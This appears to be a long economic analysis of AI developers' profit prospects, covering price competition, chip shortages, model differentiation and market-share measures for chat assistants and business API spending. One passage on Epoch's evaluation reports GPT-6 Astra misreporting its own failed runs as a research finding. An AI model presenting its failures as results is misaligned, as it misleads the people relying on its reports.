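Embedding has the most support so far, at least in programming. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts Claude Code's share of business coding at 54 percent. It attributes Anthropic's advantage to customers having built the agent into their testing, software releases and compliance, so that a better model elsewhere wouldn't easily dislodge it. According to Rijo, Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers spend roughly nine times what they did a year earlier. They may be spending more because they like the product or have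 found more uses for it, so the figure doesn't show that they would struggle to leave.

Lock-in also doesn't guarantee a profit over a customer's whole stay. If developers know that a customer will be worth an extra $500,000 once it is locked in, they can compete beforehand by offering discounts of up to $500,000 to sign it.

Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think such a contest is under way. They argue that the big cloud companies and their AI partners can charge too little because their accounts understate what chips cost. If a company spreads the cost of $30 billion of chips over six years, it reports $5 billion a year. If the chips are useful for only three years, the true cost is $10 billion a year. Kshirsagar and Chen expect this hidden subsidy to last long enough for Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google to lock in business customers.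 A crash might not help newcomers either, because old chips would soon be obsolete, unlike fibre from the telecom boom, which stayed useful for decades.

Two later developments weaken Kshirsagar and Chen's case. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The H100 dates from 2022, so it was gaining value at an age when they would have expected it to be nearly worthless. The partnerships have also loosened, since OpenAI now sells its models through Amazon, and Anthropic sells Claude through Microsoft and Google.

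### If progress doesn't slow

Narayanan and Kapur assume in their forecast that progress in training will slow. They describe developers as on a treadmill, spending more than their revenue on training the next model, and expect price competition to take full effect once the treadmill slows. They don't expect AI to stop improving even then, because developers could still make better tools or let models compute for longer on each request.

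While developers keep releasing better models, customers aren't choosing between identical ones. If the best model saves them $2 more per unit in staff time than its rival, and the rival charges its running cost of $3, the leader can charge up to $5. It loses that premium when the rival catches up, but a new release can restore it. Kshirsagar and Chen thought in 2025 that models' abilities were levelling off, but by late 2026 this clearly hadn't happened. The forecast may still be right once the market settles, but that could be many years away.

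The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo doubt that rapid progress would rescue profits. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), they argue that a developer has to spend whatever it earns on the next training run or fall behind. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Their warning example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but the company needed a rescue by 1980 because it had spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead. In a 1986 paper, David Teece instead blamed EMI's trouble on its lack of a sales and service network like those of General Electric and other rivals. If he is right, an AI developer with strong products and distribution might avoid the same trouble.

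Both routes to low profits might disappoint shareholders, but only a price war would stop a leader from using its sales to pull ahead. A price war leaves the leader with no money for its next model. On Garicano and Saa-Requejo's treadmill, the leader has plenty of money and spends it all on research, as the compounding argument requires.

### What a shortage of chips does to prices

SemiAnalysis makes the main objection to the commodity argument. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue that competition won't remove the leaders' profits because customers will pay extra for the best model and because no developer has enough computing power to serve everyone.

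The economist Francis Edgeworth identified the effect of limited capacity in 1897. Suppose customers want 10 billion units and will pay up to $10 for each, while running costs are still $3 per unit. If each of two developers can serve the whole market, they undercut each other down to $3. If each can serve only 6 billion units, the one with the lower price leaves 4 billion to its rival. The rival can charge $10 for those and earn $28 billion after running costs, so it has no reason to follow the price down to $3. If each can serve only 5 billion units, both can sell all their units at $10, so neither gains from cutting its price.

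In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent within the year. At a 70 percent margin, the price is more than three times the running cost, so competition hadn't pushed prices down to cost, as Bertrand's model predicts it would. They attribute the rise mainly to cheaper production. Better software could make one recent Nvidia chip produce about 14 times as many tokens per second. Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, yet they think it earned a higher margin on each token afterwards. A falling token price is therefore poor evidence that profits are disappearing.

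But scarce chips also raise developers' costs. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, including training, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The research firm Sacra puts the third-quarter figure at $1.72. Anthropic bought some computing power at short notice that quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and a donation programme, fell from 19 to 15 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

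This complicates the comparison with Bertrand's model, where the relevant cost is that of serving one more customer. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a July 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts Anthropic's margin on its Fable model at probably over 80 percent, but perhaps lower on the last chips it rents. If Anthropic has to rent expensive extra chips to take on a customer, its price may be much closer to the cost of serving that customer than the average margin suggests. In that case, much of the profit comes from cheap contracts signed before the shortage.

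Chip suppliers could also take more of this profit. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that AI chips used 9 percent of the output of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2025, and cite a projection of 90 percent for 2027. They think the gains from scarcity are going to TSMC, Nvidia and the makers of memory chips. Nishball and colleagues agree about the memory makers, but find that TSMC and Nvidia have barely raised their prices, which leaves more profit for the developers. The two companies could still choose to raise them.

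Narayanan and Kapur consider the shortage temporary, as it was for the railways. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Long contracts protect it if the shortage continues, but if the shortage ends and token prices collapse, Anthropic will still have to pay, much as the telecom companies did.

### One large seller of cheap tokens

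Low token prices don't prove that several developers will survive, because one developer can take most of the API market even when prices equal running costs. If two identical models each cost $3 to run and sell for $3, customers have no reason to prefer either, so habit alone could send 90 percent of them to one seller. That seller would dominate the market but make no profit. If instead one developer can run its model for $2.50 while everyone else needs $3, it can charge $2.99, win every customer and keep 49 cents a unit.

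The commodity argument is harder to square with a leader that also charges high prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp. That same spring, Nishball and colleagues estimated Anthropic's margin at over 70 percent. A shortage could explain why every developer's margin was high, but not why so many customers chose Anthropic. They evidently saw a difference between the models or the products.

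Narayanan and Kapur could reply that customers chose Claude Code, which is a product, and that this supports the second half of their argument. But this can only be part of the answer because, by their own account, Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from its API in early 2026.

### How much developers will keep

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect developers to keep little of the value they create. A customer might be willing to pay a lot for a good model but won't have to if a comparable one is cheap. They think most of the benefit will go to chip suppliers and to organisations that use AI well. A tax office, for example, can already use existing models to find suspicious returns. It still has to legally justify each decision and handle appeals, so a slightly better model would add little.

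They also argue that open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. In their example, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 costs $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25. But the limit isn't very tight if one seller can charge 22 times as much as another. Nishball and colleagues think open models put little pressure on Opus prices because they are still noticeably worse at real office work.

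Cheaper models do put some pressure on AI developers. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to them was "existential". Nolan reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the increase would have been about a tenth larger without them.

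At the other extreme, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, thought in July that Anthropic could become the first company worth $6 trillion. They forecast a third-quarter profit of over $1 billion, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. That loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the donation programme, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. Their forecast of the underlying business was therefore reasonable, though one profitable quarter during a shortage is weak evidence about a market with no shortage.

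Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects high margins and commodity prices to coexist. He argues that people who depend on coding agents will keep paying for the best, and says he would pay $2,000 a month himself. He expects OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google to serve these users as an oligopoly, much like today's cloud companies. For narrower tasks, businesses would adapt an open-weight model until it was good enough and then leave it in place, and many suppliers would compete to run it cheaply.

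Lambert also predicts that the leaders' API businesses will decay over the next five to ten years. Developers would put their best models into their own products first and offer them through the API later, to save computing power and stop rivals from training on the models' answers. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still sold their best public models through their APIs.

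## The case for several lasting winners with different products

A price war is likely only if customers don't mind which developer they buy from. If programmers prefer Claude and novelists prefer ChatGPT, each developer can charge its customers well above the running cost without losing them to the other. Several firms could then make money for years, even though they sell similar lists of products.

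### How a preference protects a price

Suppose two developers can each serve a whole market of 10 billion units at a running cost of $3 per unit. Half of the demand comes from programmers and half from writers. Each group will pay up to $6 for the model it prefers and $4 for the other one. If both developers charge $6, each sells 5 billion units to its own group and earns $15 billion above running costs. Neither has a reason to start a price war, because a developer would have to charge less than $4 to win the other group as well, and would then earn less than $10 billion on all 10 billion units.

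The protection depends on how strong the preference is. If each group would pay $5.50 for the other model, a developer could charge just under $5.50, win every customer and earn almost $25 billion. In this example, undercutting is profitable when the preference is worth less than $1.50 a unit. Copying a rival's best features can therefore backfire, because it makes the two products closer substitutes and a price war more likely.

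Even so, rising training costs could leave a market with room for several products but too few sales to fund several frontier developers.

### Who used which model in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what API customers choose. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one works partly at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

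Their main source is OpenRouter, the aggregator. They collected prices and usage from its website and archived copies, and analysed usage from January to early December 2025. OpenRouter also sorts a random sample of requests into twelve uses, from programming to trivia. The other source is Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose records show how many tokens each business customer used with each model each day from July 2023 to June 2025.

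Both samples are unrepresentative. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming made up nearly half of their recent usage. They also chose a service designed for trying many models, so they probably want more variety than a bank that signs a contract with one developer. Azure's customers include more established companies, but they had little to choose from, since Azure didn't yet offer Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were the only widely used ones there. Neither sample covers people who use ChatGPT or another chat assistant directly.

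No model led in every use on OpenRouter, though Google's models led in just over half of the twelve uses at the end of 2025. Programmers mostly preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. Models with similar benchmark scores often came first in different uses, which is what horizontal differentiation would produce. Even people working in the same coding app chose different models.

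Customers also differed in how good a model they wanted. Demirer and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 using an index of eight benchmarks. In the 30 days to December 6, 2025, the usage-weighted average score was 0.51 in programming, 0.47 in science, 0.37 in trivia and 0.32 in translation. Role-play relied on much weaker models than programming. The best model available scored above 0.7, so even programmers sent much of their work to cheaper models, although the study describes programming as close to the frontier.

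The prices that customers paid are harder to interpret. Companies trying to improve web pages' search rankings paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while translation cost 17 cents and legal work only 16 cents. Demirer and colleagues treat these prices as signs of each group's willingness to pay for quality, but it would be odd if lawyers cared less about quality than anyone else. A customer who pays 16 cents may have found a cheap model that was good enough, and might have paid ten times as much if that model hadn't been available.

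Usage was also much more concentrated within individual task categories than across OpenRouter as a whole. Translation had an HHI of nearly 8,000, and programming, health and marketing had HHIs between 3,000 and 5,000. If three equal segments each had a different monopolist, the HHI would be 10,000 in every segment but only 3,333 overall. Several firms can do well in such a market while most customers have little real choice.

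### What a new release takes from its rivals

Demirer and colleagues also looked at what happened to existing models when a new one came out. If two products compete closely, a better version of one should take customers from the other. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio:

diversion ratio = usage that an existing product loses to the new one ÷ usage that the new one gains

Suppose a new model gains 100 units of usage a day. Its predecessor loses 90, a rival loses 5, and the other 5 come from work that nobody did with AI before. The diversion ratio is 90 percent for the predecessor and 5 percent for the rival, so the rival barely competes with the new model. If the rival had lost 50 units, the two would be close competitors.

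For each major release on OpenRouter, the economists tracked the new model and the five most popular existing ones for 20 days before and after the launch. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, with little effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 4 Sonnet later took usage mainly from 3.7 Sonnet. Customers seem to have regarded successive Sonnets as better and worse versions of one product, and other developers' models as different products.

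Other launches added usage without visibly taking it from existing models. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, total usage grew roughly in step with usage of the new model. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, yet usage of Claude 4 Sonnet stayed on its earlier trend. Grok was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app, so some of the added usage may have been for work that nobody would have paid for. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less clear case. As it gained users, the growth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flattened, but without a sudden break at the launch.

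In a fast-growing market, a rival can lose customers to a competitor and still grow, for example by 4 percent when it would otherwise have grown by 10 percent. Twenty days is also too short to detect switching by companies that take months to test a new model.

Habit could explain the Sonnet pattern as well as taste does. Moving from one Sonnet to the next may require little more than changing a model's name, while moving to Gemini can mean rewriting instructions and testing everything again. Customers would then stay with Anthropic even if they didn't particularly like its models. New customers haven't formed habits yet, so if different kinds of new customers consistently choose different developers, taste is the better explanation.

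### Equal scores, different work

Frontier models can differ by subject even when their overall benchmark scores are similar, and those similar scores are a large part of the argument that the models are interchangeable. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

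Epoch also gave models some of its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders checked the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 65 percent means the work met 65 percent of those standards, so someone would still have to fix or reject it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

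In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65 percent, much as they did on the index. Hong (2026) tested six models, including their successors, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Even the two models at the top of the index fell short, so a high score there doesn't guarantee that a model can do a given job.

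Another test did find a difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models for SemiAnalysis on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the researchers considered it poor at software engineering.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
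| Epoch's index | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Fable 5.1: 164 | Lee |
| Software engineering part of the index | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Fable 5.1: 167 | Lee |
| Epoch's own work, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% | Hong and colleagues |
| GDPx, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3% | Fable 5.2: 16.4% | Kan and colleagues |

These results suggest that a bank and a software company could sensibly choose different developers. They are weaker evidence that each would choose the same developer again a year later. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPx with 12 percent when SemiAnalysis launched the test on November 1, but GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it within four weeks. The index scores also change. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure and level with Google's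 Gemini 4 Argon.

Some of the differences also come from policy. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues think this was probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more of the tasks on safety grounds. That might give a biologist good reason to pay for Gemini, but Google could lose this advantage as soon as a rival relaxed its rules. Kan and colleagues also found OpenAI's latest models very unpleasant to work with, despite their high scores. Differences in taste like this could keep some customers with Anthropic or Google if prices were equal.

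### What people use each assistant for

Consumers associate the two best-known assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini, with somewhat different jobs. Pink's *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting* describes a Morning Consult poll in which Gemini led for uses close to web search. About 53 percent of people linked it with quick answers and 51 percent with health information. ChatGPT led for rewriting text, at 51 percent, and also for learning skills, children's homework and passing the time in conversation. Neither had gained ground on the other since January 2026.

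Claude grew by appealing especially to high earners and people with postgraduate degrees. Over about four months, the share of all respondents who actively used it rose from roughly 5 to 9 percent. That share doubled from 8.5 to 17.1 percent among people earning at least $100,000 a year, and rose from 7.3 to 15 percent among those with postgraduate degrees. ChatGPT's share fell from about 68 to 63 percent among the high earners. Many of Claude's users must have been new, so they can't have chosen it out of habit.

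No single use seems to have drawn high earners to Claude. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) reports how far each brand stood above or below expectations among high earners in January for 17 uses. Gemini was 10 points above for quick answers and 13 below for creating content, while Claude stayed between 3 points below and 4 above for every use. Claude's segment was a valuable type of customer rather than a particular use. Claude turns 13 percent of its users into paying subscribers, the highest rate among the major assistants, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*.

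But a segment made up of rich, educated people is open to any company that can please them. OpenAI and Google want the same customers, and these surveys give no evidence that Claude does anything for them that a rival couldn't.

The division of jobs between ChatGPT and Gemini is also weaker than it looks. Morning Consult asked which assistants come to mind for a job, while PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, reports which ones people said they had used. For learning, 70 percent had used ChatGPT and 60 percent Gemini, so at least 30 percent must have used both. For managing money, the figures were 66 and 54 percent, so at least 20 percent had used both. Evidently, many people know which assistant is supposed to be best at a job but still use the other one for it.

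People also feel less attached to their assistants. Between Pink's two surveys, average emotional connection on a 1-to-7 scale fell from 4.06 to 3.65 for ChatGPT and from 3.80 to 3.35 for Gemini. Usage held up, so people don't need to be fond of an assistant to keep using it. But if they come to see it as a tool, a developer will find it harder to charge extra for its personality.

### Lambert's two tiers

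Nathan Lambert's forecast of an expensive frontier oligopoly alongside cheap open-weight models divides customers by their work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he distinguishes people whose work constantly presents new problems from businesses that automate the same task repeatedly. An engineer using an assistant would belong to the first group, and a company automating invoice sorting to the second.

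Lambert thinks closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, handle unfamiliar work better than open-weight models with similar benchmark scores. He expects this advantage to grow because closed-model developers can train on feedback from people who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They can also design the model, its tools and the computers that run it to fit together, while an open-weight model has to work in many companies' systems. In the June 2026 Interconnects essay *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, he compares choosing a closed model to buying an iPhone, which many people do to avoid small annoyances even though a cheaper phone would work.

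He doesn't expect the frontier developers to capture most of the value. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years, but that open-weight models will create more value in total, spread across a great many companies.

The cheap tier has grown quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69.1 percent by mid-2026, counting only tokens from models he could classify. Their share of spending was surely much smaller. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as the others, they would account for only about 18 percent of spending. Both tiers could be thriving at once, as Lambert predicts.

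Some customers also behave as he expects. An OpenAI open-weight model from August 2025 still handled 36 percent as many tokens on OpenRouter as Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model released weeks before Tunguz made the comparison. According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*, the American telephone company AT&T uses open-weight models for about 25 percent of its AI work and expects to reach 80 percent. AT&T evidently considers most of its AI work routine enough for the cheap tier.

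The tiers may not stay separate. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that took first place on a public leaderboard for building web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* treats this as a sign that open-weight models have become real competitors at the frontier, but warns that companies can game benchmarks. Building web pages is programming, the work Lambert thinks people will pay most for. He could reply that he would expect an open-weight model to look better on a leaderboard than it is.

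Even if the tiers last, they explain only why expensive and cheap models can coexist, not why the expensive tier would keep two or three developers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents to the same engineers, so they need some difference between their products, or a shortage of computing power, to keep from undercutting each other.

### One developer can serve several segments

Customers who want different products don't necessarily need different suppliers. A car maker can sell both vans and sports cars, and an AI developer can sell a range of models. Demirer and colleagues found that industries on Azure differed in the models they used most, even though nearly all of the popular models were OpenAI's.

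Anthropic's range also covers several levels of quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but well worth using for long and difficult tasks. Two models from one developer can differ more than models from different developers. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 met that standard on 16.1 percent of the 240 projects, compared with 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

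If fine-tuning alone is enough to satisfy both novelists and programmers, economies of scope let the leader enter its rivals' segments cheaply. For several firms to last, their differences have to come from something harder to reproduce, such as Google's search data or years of feedback from programmers.

### Whether rivals copy the differences away

Developers do copy features that sell. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April with a version of Codex that also ran in a terminal, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Anthropic began offering tools that let a model operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI launched its own computer-using agent three months later. By 2026 both companies sold such tools through their APIs, and OpenAI used them to run the same safety test on both companies' models.

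A copied feature may be better or worse than the original. In September 2026, Jozefiak wrote in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* that OpenAI's new model was a generation ahead of Claude at using his computer, even though Anthropic had started first. The difference was large enough for him to pay OpenAI as well, although his agent still ran on Anthropic's models. He is only one user, but his case shows that products can differ without dividing customers neatly between suppliers.

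Specialists are more at risk from copying. Among high earners in Morning Consult's January survey, the writing tool Grammarly scored 26 points above expectations for rewriting text, and the design tool Canva scored 23 points above for creating content. No general assistant came close to either figure on any use. By the next survey, awareness of Grammarly and Canva as AI tools had fallen by 2 to 3 points, while general assistants such as Claude had become better known. Both specialists still led in their own uses or shared the lead with ChatGPT, so a strong position in one use can survive for a while even as people come to associate AI with general assistants.

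The models' answers may be growing alike as well. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that pattern continues, models will become more alike as they improve.

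Models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. A customer has little reason to prefer one developer for that task. But these tests covered only short answers. The gap that SemiAnalysis found in 2026 was on difficult tasks from fields such as chip design and law, where models have more room to differ.

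## How concentrated the markets are now

Several developers had many customers in late 2026, but their market shares depend heavily on what one counts. ChatGPT has less than half of the market for chat assistants by one measure and more than four fifths by another. Businesses spend far more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's, although nearly as many businesses pay OpenAI as pay Anthropic.

### Users and sessions of chat assistants

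The lower figure for ChatGPT comes from Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that estimates app and web use and counts each assistant's unique users across both. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts as one user, and someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts once for each. ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026. At the end of May it was 46.4 percent, against 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

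The higher figure comes from counting how often people use each assistant. Graphite, a marketing agency, adds up website visits and app sessions estimated by the traffic firm Similarweb. A website visit ends after 30 minutes without activity or at midnight, and an app session is a period of active use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in September, over 81 percent of the total for six services. None of the other five (Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek) reached 10 percent.

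### Why the two counts differ

Suppose 100 people use assistant A, and 50 of them also start using assistant B. A still has 100 users and B now has 50, so A's share of the combined user count falls from 100 to 67 percent.

Suppose each person opens A 20 times a month, and those who also use B open B five times. A gets 2,000 sessions and B gets 250, so A has 89 percent of the total. Both shares are correct, but someone who saw only the first might think A had lost a third of its customers.

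Overlap between the apps' users explains only a small part of the gap. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86 percent of American users regularly used just one chatbot app. The average was about 1.17 apps per person. If Sensor Tower's users had the same average, ChatGPT's 46.4 percent of the user counts would mean that about 54 percent of them used ChatGPT, still far below 81 percent.

Most of the remaining gap must come from ChatGPT's users opening it more often, or from errors in the estimates. Dividing Graphite's September sessions by Sensor Tower's May users gives about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and at most 11 or 12 for each Gemini user. Time spent differed much less. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that in November 2025 ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in the app and Gemini's spent 11. A fivefold difference in sessions looks high,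 even if people open ChatGPT more often for shorter conversations.

Graphite's figure warrants caution. Its earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, compared Similarweb's estimates of search traffic with eight websites' own records and found that they mostly rose and fell together. It made no such comparison for apps, which accounted for 83 percent of AI use. The estimates also seem to have changed. The earlier study put all AI use at 45 billion sessions a month in late 2025, but the newer figures imply about 55 billion that September. Adding DeepSeek to the list can hardly explain the whole difference.

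Graphite's chief executive also discloses a financial interest in making AI look large, because the agency helps companies appear in search results and AI answers. This interest is more of a reason to doubt the total than to doubt ChatGPT's share of it.

ChatGPT's lead is much smaller on the web. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which also uses Similarweb's estimates, gives ChatGPT 56.6 percent of October's web visits to the seven largest chatbots, with Gemini at 24.7 and Claude at 11.7. If the web still makes up only 17 percent of use, ChatGPT would need about 86 percent of app sessions to reach 81 percent overall. Counting only apps understates Claude's size. Sensor Tower attributes much of Claude's growth to the web, and ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026.

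Measured concentration also depends on which rivals are counted. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 percent of American adults surveyed in February said they ever used ChatGPT, and 24 percent said the same of Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot (17 percent) and Meta AI (14 percent) came next, ahead of Claude (6 percent). Graphite's six services include neither Copilot nor Meta AI, and adding them would lower its 81 percent figure. But Pew's figures include people who use an assistant only twice a year, so they make the smaller services look closer to ChatGPT than they are in daily use.

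For a publisher or a shop, the useful number may be how many visitors an assistant sends. *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied 95% of the visitors who reached websites from AI assistants in August. Gemini supplied less than 3%, even though Google had announced a billion monthly users for its app. This small share is weak evidence of how much people use Gemini, because an assistant can answer a question without sending the user to a website.

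### ChatGPT's share over time

ChatGPT's share of users, web visits and sessions has fallen. Sensor Tower estimated its share at 65.3 percent in December 2024 and 52.8 percent a year later, according to Digital Applied (2026), and at 46.4 percent in May 2026. Apptopia's figures for apps show a faster fall, from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Over that year, Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent and Grok from 1.6 to 15.2 percent. On the web, Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT falling from roughly 76 to 53 percent in a year.

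Graphite's estimates fell less, from 89 percent in late 2025 to 81 percent in September 2026. Some of that decline comes from adding DeepSeek, which the earlier study of five services didn't include.

ChatGPT lost share mainly because its rivals were growing faster. Its app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, sooner after launch than any app before it. Its sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to grow again.

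The decline may also have stopped. Apptopia found that ChatGPT's share of daily app users in the United States rose in June, for the first time in eleven months. Its daily users fell by 1.7 percent, but several rivals lost a larger proportion of theirs. Grok had lost 28.2 percent of its American daily users since April, so a newcomer that wins a tenth of this market in a year can evidently lose much of that share within a few months.

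None of these figures measures revenue. Most people use an assistant for free, and average revenue per user can change quickly. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's revenue per American mobile user rose from less than 50 cents in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026. A developer with a tenth of the users could have much more or much less than a tenth of the revenue.

### What businesses spend

*2026* (2026), published in November by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, is the best-known estimate of what businesses spend on models through APIs. It estimates that Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent.

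The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers for these estimates between September 8 and 26, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic looks dominant, and the page that carries the estimates opens by congratulating the company on its stock market listing. Other evidence also puts Anthropic first among business customers, but by a smaller margin.

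Google's API sales probably grew even though its share fell by more than half. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses' annual spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold, from $33 billion to $177 billion. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales would have more than doubled.

API spending is also only part of the market. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) puts the API at about 45 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which would be about $31 billion a year at the company's third-quarter rate. If that is 55 percent of API spending, the whole API market is about $56 billion, less than a third of the $177 billion. This rough calculation combines figures from different sources, but it shows how much business spending the API shares leave out.

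Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together take in $24 billion of the $34 billion a year that businesses spend on AI coding tools, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69 percent of all business spending on using AI, up from 50 percent in 2025.

Counting tokens instead of dollars would make the leaders look weaker. Open-weight models handled 19 percent of businesses' tokens but accounted for 4 percent of their spending, because the average price per million tokens was 13 cents for open-weight models and 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, for every 100 million tokens, businesses would pay about $2.50 for the 19 million on open-weight models and $57 for the other 81 million.

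### Who pays Anthropic and OpenAI

Ramp supplies payment cards and expense software to American businesses, so it can measure what its customers pay without surveying them. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of those businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so many must have paid both companies.

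This measure counts customers, so a business with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends a million dollars. That helps explain why Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 4 percentage points here but by 24 in Menlo Ventures' estimate of API spending. The two sources also cover different businesses, and payment records can miss AI features bundled with other software.

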